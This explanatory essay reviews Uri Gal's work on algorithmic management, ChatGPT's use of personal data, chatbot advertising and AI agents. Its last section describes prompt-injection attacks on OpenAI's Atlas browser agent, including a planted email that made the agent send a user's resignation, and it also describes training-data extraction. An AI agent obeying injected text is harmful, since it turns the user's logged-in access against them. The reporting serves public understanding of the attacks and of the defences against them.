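# Uri Gal on AI risks, privacy and regulation

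## Software that scores and steers employees

Uri Gal is Professor of Business Information Systems at the University of Sydney Business School. According to *Uri Gal*, a Sydney Business Insights profile on the school's website, Gal holds a PhD from Case Western Reserve University and studies the organisational and ethical aspects of digital technologies, especially how algorithms change the nature of work. Gal also writes about AI for general readers, mostly in The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics.

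Much of Gal's research concerns people analytics, the use of data and algorithms to hire, assess, monitor and direct employees. The data may come from email traffic, sales figures or badges that record employees' movements and tone of voice. Algorithmic management is a broader term for the use of software to make or shape decisions about workers that managers used to make. According to *Algorithmic Management*, Lee and colleagues developed the concept in 2015 to describe how the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Lyft managed workers they did not formally employ. The practice has since spread to ordinary employers, including retailers, warehouses, banks and consulting firms.

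### The vicious cycle

Gal began to develop a critique with Tina Blegind Jensen and Mari-Klara Stein. In a short conference paper, *People Analytics in the Age of Big Data*, Gal, Jensen and Stein (2017) pointed out that companies were now applying to people techniques previously used for supply chains, and called for research on the consequences. They made the full argument in *Breaking the vicious cycle of algorithmic management* (Gal, Jensen and Stein, 2020), published in the journal Information and Organization. There they challenged the software's advocates, who promise managers unbiased, evidence-based decisions and promise workers more room for personal and professional growth.

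The paper's standard is best suited to testing that second promise because it comes from virtue ethics, the tradition that asks whether a practice helps people develop good character and live well. On this view, people acquire honesty, patience or good judgement much as they acquire a craft, by practising and seeing the results. Software could therefore be accurate, lawful and profitable and still fail if it took away employees' opportunities to exercise their own judgement.

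Gal and colleagues identify three ethical challenges:

- Opacity is the condition in which the people affected by an algorithm cannot see how it reaches its results.
- Datafication means turning a person's conduct and qualities into data, which then stand in for the person. Researchers at the University of St.Gallen describe it as translating an employee's contribution, personality and relationships into zeros and ones.
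- Nudging means steering choices by arranging the options, without forbidding any. Online shops do it to their customers too.

The paper's thesis is that these three can form a vicious cycle that limits people's ability to cultivate virtue and to flourish. This conceptual argument gives reasons to expect harm and describes a mechanism to look for, but an employer cannot use it to estimate how many workers are harmed or how badly.

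Suppose a company uses software to give each of its sales staff a performance score out of 100. The software counts their calls, times their replies to messages and rates their tone of voice. Calls make up 50 percent of the score, reply speed 30 percent and tone 20 percent. One saleswoman gets 75 for calls, 60 for speed and 90 for tone, so her score is 0.5 × 75 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 73.5. She and her manager see only this total. She does not know that calls make up half of it, so she does not think to explain that she made few calls this week because she spent an hour talking a customer out of a product he did not need.

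Opacity thus makes datafication easier. Neither of them can see what produced her score, so they discuss only the score at her review, and the hour of honest advice is left out. The software also nudges her. Ten minutes into each call, a message appears on her screen saying that top performers usually finish about now. She is still allowed to keep talking, but she starts to wind up sooner. Her mark for calls rises to 100 and her mark for tone falls to 80. Her overall score rises to 84, which makes her a better saleswoman by the only measure in use.

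Her shorter calls now go back into the software as data, where they strengthen the statistical link between brevity and high scores. The engineers adjust the weights and the timing of the prompt, and she cannot see these changes any more than she could see the original formula. The employer also has a lasting reason to record more. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, cites Gal and colleagues to support the point that AI processes become more effective the more data they receive. Whether she ever agreed to the recording is a separate question, and a similar one arises over the data behind ChatGPT. After a year she is very good at scoring well, but she has had much less practice at deciding how much time a customer deserves, a kind of judgement the job used to teach.

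The sales team is an illustration, not a case from the paper, and a real firm might start the loop at a different point, for instance by introducing the prompts first and adding the score later. Gal had already imagined a similar case in *Predictive algorithms are no better at telling the future* (2018), in which a company ranks newly hired salespeople by their test results, earlier reviews and demographics, then gives more training to those at the top. Those recruits sell more, as the ranking predicted, but they have also had better training. An advantage of this version is that a company could test it by assigning the extra training by lottery and seeing whether the ranking still predicts who sells most.

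The word "nudging" is the weak point in the cycle. A prompt that the saleswoman can ignore without consequence is a nudge. If her score decides her bonus, or whether she keeps her job, the prompt is closer to an order. *Artificial Intelligence and work* lists penalties alongside nudges among the tools of algorithmic management. This objection barely weakens the argument, since penalties would push her conduct the same way and harder. But a remedy aimed only at manipulative design would miss much of what steers people at work.

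### Three remedies

Gal and colleagues propose that organisations treat people analytics as a "fallible companion technology", introduce new roles and practices, and adopt different principles of technical design. They do not ask organisations to give the software up. In the sales team, the first proposal might mean that the manager uses the score to start a conversation and is free to disregard it. The second might mean a member of staff who checks the scoring and hears complaints about it. The third might mean a screen that shows the saleswoman the three components with their weights and lets her add a note about the long call.

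On this reading, the remedies conflict slightly. An employee who knows that calls make up half her score can raise it by dialing numbers that nobody will answer. HRM Online, a trade magazine for personnel managers, reported Gal's research on employees who enter false productivity data or arrange spreadsheets to make themselves look better. Showing employees the formula is safest when little depends on the score, so the design remedy depends on the first remedy, that managers treat the score as fallible.

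Gal's practical work also suggests that he does not think the technology is beyond repair. *People Analytics* (Gal, Riemer and colleagues, 2019), a report produced with the consultancy Capgemini, surveys the software on the market, sorts it into five types, goes through three of Capgemini's client projects and advises companies on how to start their own.

### Two essays for general readers

Gal published several of these ideas in the press before they appeared in a journal. In a February 2017 essay in The Conversation, he argued on ethical and practical grounds that algorithms will not necessarily lead to utopian workplaces.

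Gal's ethical case begins with the loss of privacy when employers track phones, email and browsing or issue monitoring badges. He also argues that breaking work into small measurable operations dehumanises it, citing the British supermarket chain Tesco, whose tracking devices follow employees step by step. Another concern is opacity. Employees can ask a manager to explain a decision, but algorithms are complex and often proprietary, so their decisions can feel arbitrary. Gal also worries about prediction. Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank, used algorithms to identify employees who resembled earlier leavers. If a company lets such a forecast influence promotion or dismissal, Gal argues, it punishes people for something they have not done.

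Gal doubts that the software is objective. Somebody has to decide whether performance means revenue, colleagues' feedback or "engagement", and how much each should count. An algorithm trained on a company's past promotions will reproduce any ethnic preference in those promotions. Employees who see no benefit in a system feed it inaccurate data, which Gal says is particularly common in law and other professional firms. A company that hires applicants who resemble its current stars ends up with more of the same kind of people. Gal recommends human oversight and a process visible to those it affects. He adds that a large, hierarchical company will probably get more from people analytics than a small start-up.

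The essay covers opacity and much of datafication three years before the paper, but not nudging or virtue. The paper added the link between the complaints and a standard by which to judge them. The early material comes closest to virtue when HRM Online quotes Gal as saying that people who take less part in decisions become "less skilled" as managers. If he is right, the cycle weakens the manager's judgement as well as the saleswoman's, and the remedy of human oversight relies on the manager's judgement.

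On 19 June 2023 the German publisher Axel Springer told staff at Bild, the country's best-selling newspaper, that it would part with colleagues whose tasks AI or automated processes would perform. The cuts affected about 200 of some 1,000 employees and were part of a $110 million savings programme, Fortune (2023) reported. Gal responded within days in an essay that Sydney Business Insights republished as *Replacing news editors with AI is a worry*. Open Forum, an Australian discussion site, carried it on 24 June.

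Gal argued that large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, were unfit to serve as editors for three reasons. First, they invent things. A New York lawyer had filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Second, they are biased. In one study ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers on 14 of 15 political orientation tests, and when prompted for names, it offered ten men's names for a plumber and ten women's names for a kindergarten teacher. Third, they lack accountability because they are "black boxes" that cannot meaningfully explain their choices, whereas a human editor can. Gal would let AI check grammar and analyse trends but leave the decisions to people.

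The essay repeats the research's concern about opacity almost unchanged, and its assistant under human supervision closely resembles the research's fallible companion. In the 2020 paper the harm falls on workers, but at a newspaper it also reaches readers, who depend on editors to keep falsehoods out and to hold governments to account. The essay does not use the virtue standard. It does describe an experiment that bears on nudging more directly than anything in the workplace pieces. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether to kill one person to save five and got contradictory advice, yet participants' moral judgements moved towards whatever it had recommended, even when they knew the advice came from an AI tool. The participants were not employees being scored, but the result shows that open, non-binding advice can shift judgement.

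Bild is a poor example of editors losing their jobs to AI. Axel Springer said that the cuts had nothing to do with AI and came from a restructuring of its regional operations, according to NUNS's *Germany* (2023), a report by a Serbian journalists' association. Quartz's reporting partly supports the company. Bild was dropping six of its 18 regional editions and closing two-thirds of its regional offices, but AI-related cuts were to follow. Gal recorded the denial and framed the argument as one about entrusting editing to AI "whether now or in the future", so it does not depend on why Bild made these cuts. The age of the evidence is a bigger problem, because the tests and the court brief show what ChatGPT did in the first half of 2023 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The point about accountability has dated less, because a newspaper still has to answer for what it prints.

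### The manager as the alternative

All of this invites a comparison that Gal's essays never carry out. People analytics replaces or advises managers, and managers have faults too.

The employee in the 2017 essay can ask her manager for reasons, which is a real advantage over software. But those reasons may not be the ones that moved the manager, who may have disliked her without knowing it. Software is in principle easier to check, because an auditor can submit the same file twice, changing only the name or the age, and compare the scores. Nobody can run that test on a manager who remembers the first file. This advantage stays theoretical as long as vendors keep their systems closed, so the word "proprietary" in Gal's complaint about opacity matters more than the word "complex".

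In Gal's example of bias, a promotion algorithm favours one ethnic group because the company's managers did so first. This is a good reason to reject the claim that software corrects a biased record, but it doesn't show that the managers are fairer. The software may spread the bias further, since one model can apply the same preference to every applicant a company has. The RSA, a British charity, repeats a figure that as many as 72 percent of CVs in the United States are never seen by a person.

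In the 2018 essay, Gal goes further and tells managers to trust intuition over algorithmic calculation. The arguments for this are the weakest in Gal's work on the subject. Gal objects that algorithms reason inductively, from past cases to new ones, and that nothing guarantees the future will resemble the past, but intuition has the same defect. Gal's own example of bad induction is a manager who notices that her employees with MBAs are motivated and concludes that all people with MBAs are. Gal also holds that probabilities mean nothing because complete certainty is impossible. But an employer can test a forecast of a 70 percent chance of resignation without certainty about any individual, by checking whether about 70 in 100 of the employees given that figure left. Gal is right that models trained on old patterns predict poorly when those patterns break, but concedes that managers also find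 change hard to predict.

None of this refutes the 2020 paper, because its criticism does not depend on the software being wrong. The cycle would continue even if the saleswoman's score predicted her revenue perfectly.

Who makes the final decision matters more. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, people analytics in Germany mostly informs managers, who remain responsible if they act on bad recommendations. HIIG also asks whether this will last. Where managers still decide, workers have someone to argue with. Platform workers are often worse off. *Can Work Be Meaningful Under Algorithmic Management?* (García Ruiz and Rocchi, 2026) describes platforms that answer complaints with preset replies and rarely accept appeals, and workers who do not know how low their rating can fall before the platform shuts them out. Even if a worker wins an appeal, competitors may have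 taken their place in the ranking.

### Whether such work can still build character

García Ruiz and Rocchi start from virtue ethics, as Gal and colleagues do, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They rely on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. People can get external goods, such as money, status and power, in many ways, but internal goods, such as the skill and way of life of a good nurse or farmer, come only from doing a particular activity well. MacIntyre called such activities practices. Practices need resources from institutions such as hospitals or companies, but these institutions always put them at risk, because an institution that depends on external goods may let them crowd out internal ones.

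The two papers largely agree that software splits jobs into fragments, so workers lose sight of what their task is for, and that ratings lead workers to care more about their ranking than about the standards of their trade. García Ruiz and Rocchi cite a warning from nursing research about "treating the numbers instead of the patient", but they argue that the same monitoring can free a nurse to give each patient more careful attention. They set out seven conditions under which work can stay meaningful. For example, workers need room to shape their own tasks, rewards should follow excellence as well as output, and members of a profession should deliberate together about what good work now means. These conditions overlap with the new roles and practices that Gal and colleagues call for, and nobody has yet tested all seven together either.

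Their most interesting evidence concerns workers whose employers meet none of the conditions. In Cameron's (2022) ethnography of ride-hailing drivers, some drivers played what Cameron calls a relational game. They offered water and tissues, chose the music with care and listened to passengers' troubles. They saw the app as helpful because its ratings showed how they were doing at something they cared about. Others played an efficiency game and tried to earn as much as possible per hour. The app did not show what they earned from each ride, so they kept their own accounts and came to see the algorithm as an opponent.

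The contrast suggests a correction to the vicious cycle, because how much harm a score does depends on what it measures. If the saleswoman's software counted customers who were still satisfied a year later, its prompts might well have kept her on the phone. García Ruiz and Rocchi add that some drivers try to move from 4.8 stars to 4.9 even though they gain nothing concrete by it, and interpret this as a sign of real pride in the work. A sceptic could reply that a star rating that makes people work harder for no reward is a very successful nudge. The ethnography cannot establish which interpretation is right, and drivers can find their work meaningful without becoming better people through it.

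*Algorithmic Governmentality and the Space of Ethics* (2023), an article in the journal Human Relations that takes its examples from people analytics, defends a position between the two. It argues that automated decisions and black boxes remove some opportunities for ethical conduct, but that workers and critics create others when they contest the values built into a system. The drivers fit this account, as do the employees in Gal's research who gamed their systems, although entering false data is a doubtful example of ethical conduct.

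Broader evidence on workers is thinner than the confident debate suggests. According to *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025), a review of research in the field, some workers value the apparent objectivity of algorithmic systems, while many report less control and growing uncertainty about what performance their employer expects. The uncertainty is consistent with the damage Gal and colleagues attribute to opacity, and the loss of control fits their account of steering. Neither finding shows that the software changes workers' character. To show that the saleswoman's judgement had declined, researchers would have to follow people like her from before the software arrived and test how well they handle customers without it.

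## ChatGPT and the personal data it was built on

Gal wrote *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare* (2023) for The Conversation that February, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that OpenAI had built a valuable product out of text written by members of the public, and he was concerned about people whose words the company was using even though they had no dealings with it.

Gal objects to OpenAI's use of scraping, the automated copying of web pages, to train ChatGPT on some 300 billion words from the internet, including personal information, without asking anyone's permission. Gal argues that even where the text was public, using it this way can breach contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which it was shared. Gal also objects that OpenAI gave people no procedure for checking whether it held their information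 or for requesting its deletion, and that it paid the writers nothing, although it had recently reached a valuation of US$29 billion. Gal separately objects to the collection of data that users hand over through their prompts and browsers.

### One review, followed into the model

Gal says that if you have ever written a product review, there is a good chance that ChatGPT was trained on it. Suppose that in 2014 a woman called Karen Smith reviewed a home blood-sugar monitor on a shopping site under her real name, and mentioned that her doctor had just diagnosed her with diabetes.

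*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, gives the best account of what would happen next. OpenAI gets web pages from existing collections such as Common Crawl, or with its own crawler. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words converted to numbers. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that represent statistical relations between tokens, until the model predicts the next token well. Training on Karen's review would change billions of weights very slightly.

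If anything, Gal was too cautious about the amount of text. The Canadian regulators report that the models they examined, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were trained on trillions of words, over 99 percent of them from publicly accessible sources. OpenAI told the regulators it did not screen out social media sites. It also called the personal information in the data incidental, but the regulators rejected that description because there was so much of it. Nobody outside the company can check whether this particular review was included, since OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems.

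OpenAI did not ask Karen's permission. Gal calls this "a clear violation of privacy", but European law does not always require permission. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a company may rely on "legitimate interest". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the interest must exist, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's rights must not override it. OpenAI could make a fair case for using the four stars. Using the information about diabetes would be harder to justify, since the GDPR gives health data extra protection. So "clear" is too strong as a statement of European law, though Karen may still have a moral complaint even if the use is legal.

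Another objection is that the review was already public, and Karen wanted strangers to read it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity largely to answer this objection. People who post in a particular setting expect certain people to use the information for certain purposes, and a shopper comparing monitors fits those expectations. The Canadian regulators reasoned similarly when they found that people could not have expected this use of their posts, and that no one has "carte blanche" just because the posts are accessible.

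Gal's wording makes the principle hard to apply to training, though. He says it forbids information from being "revealed" outside its original context, but training does not reveal Karen's diagnosis to anyone; only an answer that repeated it would. If the principle instead covers every flow of information, then copying the page is already a new flow, but Gal would still need to argue that this flow breaks the norms of a review site, which he does not do. That argument would be easy to make about her diabetes but rather hard to make about the star rating.

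### Whether the model keeps a copy

A technical objection to Gal's fourth premise, about checking and deletion, is that a language model does not store its training text as a database does. OpenAI made this argument to the Canadian regulators, saying that its models hold no copies of their training data and that it cannot yet "untrain" them, according to the regulators' *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

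But the company also has the training files, which store text in the ordinary sense. The regulators found that OpenAI had no retention schedule for scraped text and kept it for as long as it needed to train further models. Gal asked whether the company stores people's information, and the answer doesn't depend on how the model is structured.

The claim about the model isn't quite right either. Gal prompted ChatGPT and got back the opening passages of Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, which he used to make a point about copyright. The output is also an example of memorisation, where a model reproduces training text word for word. Later in 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began producing training text instead, some of which contained strangers' contact details. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 verbatim passages. In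 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but had not memorised most of the other books they tested.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already shown that models memorise a passage more readily the more often it occurs in the training data. Karen's review occurs once, or a few times if other sites copied it, which is far less often than a famous novel. OpenAI similarly told the regulators that personal details in its models' answers most likely come from information that is widely available online. A model could therefore repeat her diagnosis word for word, but is unlikely to.

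A false statement about Karen Smith is more likely. ChatGPT can invent facts about a named person, and the regulators found that OpenAI had never assessed how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about individuals. This could harm Karen even if no crawler ever collected her review. Gal says the right to deletion matters most when the information is wrong. Karen's common name would make that right hard to use. OpenAI gives people access to training data only when it can verify that the data relate uniquely to them. Otherwise it says only whether the name appears, so Karen would learn that her name occurs somewhere in trillions of words. When someone requests deletion, OpenAI blocks the details it has verified from appearing in answers and filters them from later training. Both processes work better for a person with a rare name, who probably needs them more because an answer about her would point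 to only one person.

The complaint about payment involves a small sum for any one review. If OpenAI's entire US$29 billion valuation were credited to the 300 billion words, and none of it to the company's engineers and computers, each word would be worth just under ten cents and a 60-word review about $5.80. The unfairness is easier to see between groups. OpenAI now licenses text from media companies, which can bargain with it, while people who write reviews have nobody to bargain for them.

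### What users type

Gal gives two examples of risky prompts, one from a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to review a draft divorce agreement and one from a programmer who asks it to check code. He writes that both texts are now in ChatGPT's "database" and can turn up in answers to other people. OpenAI did use conversations for training, but only a small subset, after separating them from users' accounts and removing some identifiers. For the divorce terms to resurface with the client's name, the conversation would have to be in that subset, the name would have to be left in, and the model would have to memorize the text from a single appearance.

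The Canadian regulators accepted the practice as proportionate, but three of the four held that OpenAI needed users' express consent because many users did not know that it trained the model on their chats or that human trainers might read them. The first visible harm came from an ordinary software fault on 20 March 2023, when, PPC Land reports, some users could see the titles of other people's conversations.

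Gal was also alarmed that OpenAI's privacy policy let it track browsing across websites and share personal information with unnamed third parties. The same complaint could fairly be made about much of the commercial web. He closes by advising us to be careful about what we share with such tools, which would help the lawyer but not Karen, since the advice comes nine years too late for her.

### The legal claims since 2023

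Seven weeks after the essay appeared, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. It suspended the ban in April 2023 in return for changes. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. These changes meant that part of Gal's fourth premise was out of date by the middle of the year.

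In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, saying that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The charge was narrower than Gal's. As the Tribunale di Roma (2026) summarises the decision, OpenAI had failed to prove that it identified a legal basis before it began training. A company could prove that without asking anyone's permission. The other charges, none of which concerned access or deletion, covered the unreported leak, the privacy policy, age checks and an information campaign that OpenAI had not carried out.

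The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 over jurisdiction rather than privacy. When a company has its main European establishment in one EU country, that country's authority leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, before the Garante decided the case, so the court held that the Garante should have passed it to Dublin. The court rejected the Garante's argument that violations already over by then stayed with Italy.

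The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law, and there may now be nobody able to decide. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland probably cannot punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. As of March 2026, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal, and no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The Garante has "temporarily" removed its decision from its website.

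European guidance has moved further than enforcement. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The Board accepted that a developer may be able to rely on legitimate interest. It also said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case. Whether a model has memorised personal data can therefore affect its legal status. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to clarify that AI training can be a legitimate interest. This change would weaken Gal's complaint about consent under European law, but not his moral complaint.

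Gal's premise about consent has found the most support in Canada. According to the federal office's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*, the four regulators agreed in May 2026 that OpenAI's original training broke the law, but they disagreed about whether the matter is resolved. The federal commissioner considers it conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved, because their laws require consent that OpenAI has not obtained for scraped data and, in their view, cannot obtain. Quebec also leaves the issue of consent open.

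The federal commissioner was persuaded mainly by a new filter, which OpenAI says it has used in training all its current models. The filter masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers of private individuals. A new model would be trained on Karen's review with her name masked, which addresses most of Gal's privacy complaint but not his complaint about payment. In OpenAI's tests on a public benchmark, the filter found 98 to 99 percent of the personal information. At that rate it would still miss 10 to 20 million items in every billion. The regulators also took the filter as proof that OpenAI could have trained the earlier models less intrusively at comparable cost. That inference is weak, because the filter may not have been feasible several years ago.

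### Who reprinted the essay

The Conversation lets others republish its articles for free, and many republished this essay. It ran on Route Fifty, which covers state and local government in the United States, on the legal research site LLRX, and on InnovationAus, which covers Australian technology policy. It also ran on The Fashion Law and on Scroll in India, and Business Standard printed the same text under its own web team's byline. SoS-VO, a security-research portal, summarised it, and the privacy company Anonyome reused its headline for a blog post that called the article "widely shared".

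These outlets repeated the argument without disputing it. OpenAI did not answer The Conversation's request for comment by the deadline, so its submissions to the Canadian regulators are the closest it came to a reply. The coverage shows that the argument reached an audience, but not that it influenced policy. The Garante was reacting to press reports of the leaked conversation titles when it imposed the Italian ban, though the timing might suggest Gal's influence. Campaigners were also making a similar case. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* objects that data is collected indiscriminately and that these models cannot uphold people's rights over it.

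### From scraped text to confidences

Gal wrote about OpenAI again in *OpenAI's data hunger raises privacy concerns* (2024), which opens with the company's opposition to SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have set basic safety standards for developers of large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, days after the article appeared. Opposing a safety bill is weak evidence of a company's plans for personal data, and Gal uses it mainly as a sign of OpenAI's attitude.

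Gal's concern has since moved to data that cannot be scraped from web pages. OpenAI had signed deals with publishers including Condé Nast and the Financial Times, and Gal suggests that its products could be used to analyse their readers' behaviour. It had invested in Opal, a webcam maker, whose footage could show people's facial expressions and be used to infer their moods. It had also launched a health venture with Thrive Global. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had co-founded Worldcoin, which said it had scanned the irises of more than 6.5 million people. Gal argues that combining such data would let OpenAI profile and influence people.

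Gal's argument depends on OpenAI combining these sources, but he says twice that there is no evidence it plans to. Worldcoin was a separate venture of Altman's, and access to a magazine's articles does not include data on its readers' habits. His point about breaches is stronger because it doesn't depend on any such plan. He cites the theft of data from Medisecure, which exposed the personal and medical details of almost half of Australians.

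By May 2025, the data was coming from conversations with the chatbot itself. In *Meta's new AI chatbot is yet another tool for harvesting data* (2025), Gal observes that people tell chatbots about their work, health and emotional struggles, and that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes its money by knowing such things. The Independent on Saturday (2025) reported that Meta AI by default kept a transcript or recording of every conversation and could draw on a user's existing social media profile. Unlike Karen, who wrote for strangers and never heard of OpenAI, a user of Meta AI chooses to talk to it. This somewhat weakens the complaint that nobody asked permission, but the user also reveals far more, and the software can answer her.

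Gal imagines a graduate who tells Meta AI about anxiety in job interviews and within days sees Instagram advertisements for anxiety medication. Five months later, Meta announced that it would use conversations with the chatbot for advertising from 16 December 2025 (Roytburg, 2025, *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*). Gal was right about the general direction, but his example fits less well because Meta said it would not use conversations about health to target advertisements. If Meta keeps to that, the graduate might see advertisements for interview coaching but not for medication.

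In Gal's other scenario, a user mentions being tired, and the chatbot recommends a brand of energy drink without disclosing that the maker paid for the suggestion. He calls such suggestions "subtle nudges", the term he and his colleagues had used for prompts that steer employees. Here the nudge would come from something many users regard as a friend, and a shopping agent could then place the order. Gal concedes that there is no evidence of Meta AI manipulating anyone.

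The app's public "discover" feed was already harming users in a simpler way. City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta's new AI app* described people accidentally publishing medical, legal and financial details there. Meta replied that chats are private by default. More than 10,000 people signed a petition by the Mozilla Foundation (2025) asking for a clearer design. This is a better case for contextual integrity than anything in the 2023 essay, because people who thought they were talking in private actually revealed the information to strangers.

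Gal's remedy is a different business model. He praises companies that earn their money from subscriptions, naming Anthropic's Claude, and says this choice protects privacy. His own earlier essay counts against this, because OpenAI was already selling subscriptions in February 2023, when Gal complained that it had built the paid product on data taken without permission. Subscriptions remove the need to exploit conversations to sell advertising, but companies still have a reason to use them to train better models. A company that sells subscriptions can also start selling advertising. Adnkronos' *ChatGPT Ads arriva in Europa* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI extended advertising to users of ChatGPT's free plans in 31 European countries, after a six-month trial in the United States.

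## AI agents that browse and shop for people

In January 2025 Gal turned from chatbots to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools or accounts, with limited human direction. In an essay that the University of Sydney republished as *‘AI agents’ promise to arrange your finances, do your taxes* (2025), he said agents could negotiate contracts, manage money and book travel. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, hoped to deploy a billion of them within a year.

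Gal's main example is an agent that buys life insurance for you. It studies your finances, health and family, collects your medical records from another AI system, bargains with the insurers' own agents and pays through your bank's agent. The insurers' agents may bargain better than yours, and you would then pay a higher premium. Your medical and financial details pass through several companies' systems. It may be hard to trace how the recommendation came about or which system caused an error. Perhaps most importantly, in Gal's view, you may become unable to intervene in your own insurance or even understand it.

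The seriousness of the bargaining risk depends on how people would fare without an agent. People who buy insurance on their own already face a company that knows far more than they do, and most cannot haggle at all, so even a mediocre agent might get them a better price. The problem of blame is harder to answer. Gal wants an agent to log all its decisions in an "audit trail" that people can easily follow. A buyer's agent would log the offers it received, but the reasons for them would be in the insurers' logs, which insurers have little reason to share. Gal also asks for harmonised international rules, standard protocols for dealings between agents, and human involvement in crucial decisions.

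Gal conceded that nobody could yet buy insurance this way. Nine months later OpenAI released an agent that could at least buy the groceries.

### OpenAI's Atlas browser

Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (21 October 2025), paying customers could try an "agent mode" in which ChatGPT operated the browser, opening tabs and clicking as a person would. Someone planning a dinner party could give it a recipe and have it find a shop, fill a cart and place the order. The agent could work inside accounts the user was logged in to, unless the user chose a logged-out mode. An optional feature called browser memories stored details from the pages a user visited so that ChatGPT could use them later.

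The agent is useful because it has access to the user's accounts, but this access also makes it risky. Browsers normally prevent a shopping site from reading a bank page open in another tab, but an agent acting as the user can use both sites. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text it reads, such as text on a web page, as an instruction. The attacker does not need the user's password, because the agent is already logged in.

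OpenAI later published an example of its own in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company's software placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

In *OpenAI's Atlas browser promises ultimate convenience* (2025), a response to the launch that the University of Sydney republished, Gal accuses OpenAI of "quietly shifting the burden of safety onto unsuspecting consumers". Gal argues that the agent needs wide access to do its job, and that one malicious line on an untrusted site can turn this access against the user. OpenAI admits its safeguards may fail, which in Gal's view leaves users with a risk most of them are unprepared to manage. Gal adds that browser memories hold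 so much personal information in one place that they will attract hackers, and perhaps one day advertisers.

OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, answered the first critics a week before Gal's essay appeared. As Nolan (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, Stuckey said the company had attacked its own system extensively to find weaknesses, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, and added overlapping safeguards and systems to detect and block attacks. Users could also choose the logged-out mode, and a "Watch Mode" would keep them aware of what the agent was doing on sensitive sites. Stuckey still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

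OpenAI does most of the work on that list itself, so it had not left safety entirely to its customers. But the last two items need the user to act, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the main defence seemed to be expecting people to watch the agent at all times. Using an agent to order groceries saves little effort if the user has to watch it. "Quietly" is unfair, though, because OpenAI said in its launch post that the safeguards would not stop every attack and advised users to limit what the agent could reach. "Unsuspecting" is easier to defend, because few people read launch posts. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that most users who download such browsers do not understand what they are sharing.

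Gal warned that attackers could exploit Atlas's autofill feature, but Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* reported that OpenAI said it prevented agents from using autofill data. Gal also imagined a script on a shopping site making the agent submit a transfer form at the user's bank. OpenAI had designed the agent to pause on financial sites until the user was watching, which makes this attack harder but does not rule it out. Gal's worry about Atlas's memories soon gained support when Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in a test that Atlas had stored queries about reproductive health services and the name of a real doctor. OpenAI replied that Atlas was not meant to remember medical details and that the company had improved its systems.

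### Atlas closes and its agent stays

OpenAI kept working on the defences, and by December 2025 it had trained a language model to attack the browser agent. The model tested each attack on a simulated agent and revised it based on the agent's reasoning. It found a new class of attacks, which OpenAI used to train a more resistant agent for all Atlas users. In its post about this work, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

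That admission affects what Gal can reasonably ask for. Gal wanted independent security audits, clearer rules on liability, and for OpenAI to "prove, not simply promise" that its safeguards could withstand determined attackers. If the problem has no complete solution, OpenAI cannot supply that proof, and an audit can only measure how often attacks succeed. The demand for liability rules still makes sense, because somebody has to bear the remaining losses. Gal also advises users to disable memories and browse in incognito mode by default, which leaves the same consumers to protect themselves.

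In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its Atlas browser. According to its help page, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas would stop working on 9 August, and its functions were moving to the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Google's Chrome browser. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the closure as part of a consolidation of products. Safety had little to do with it, though the article also reported that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' login details.

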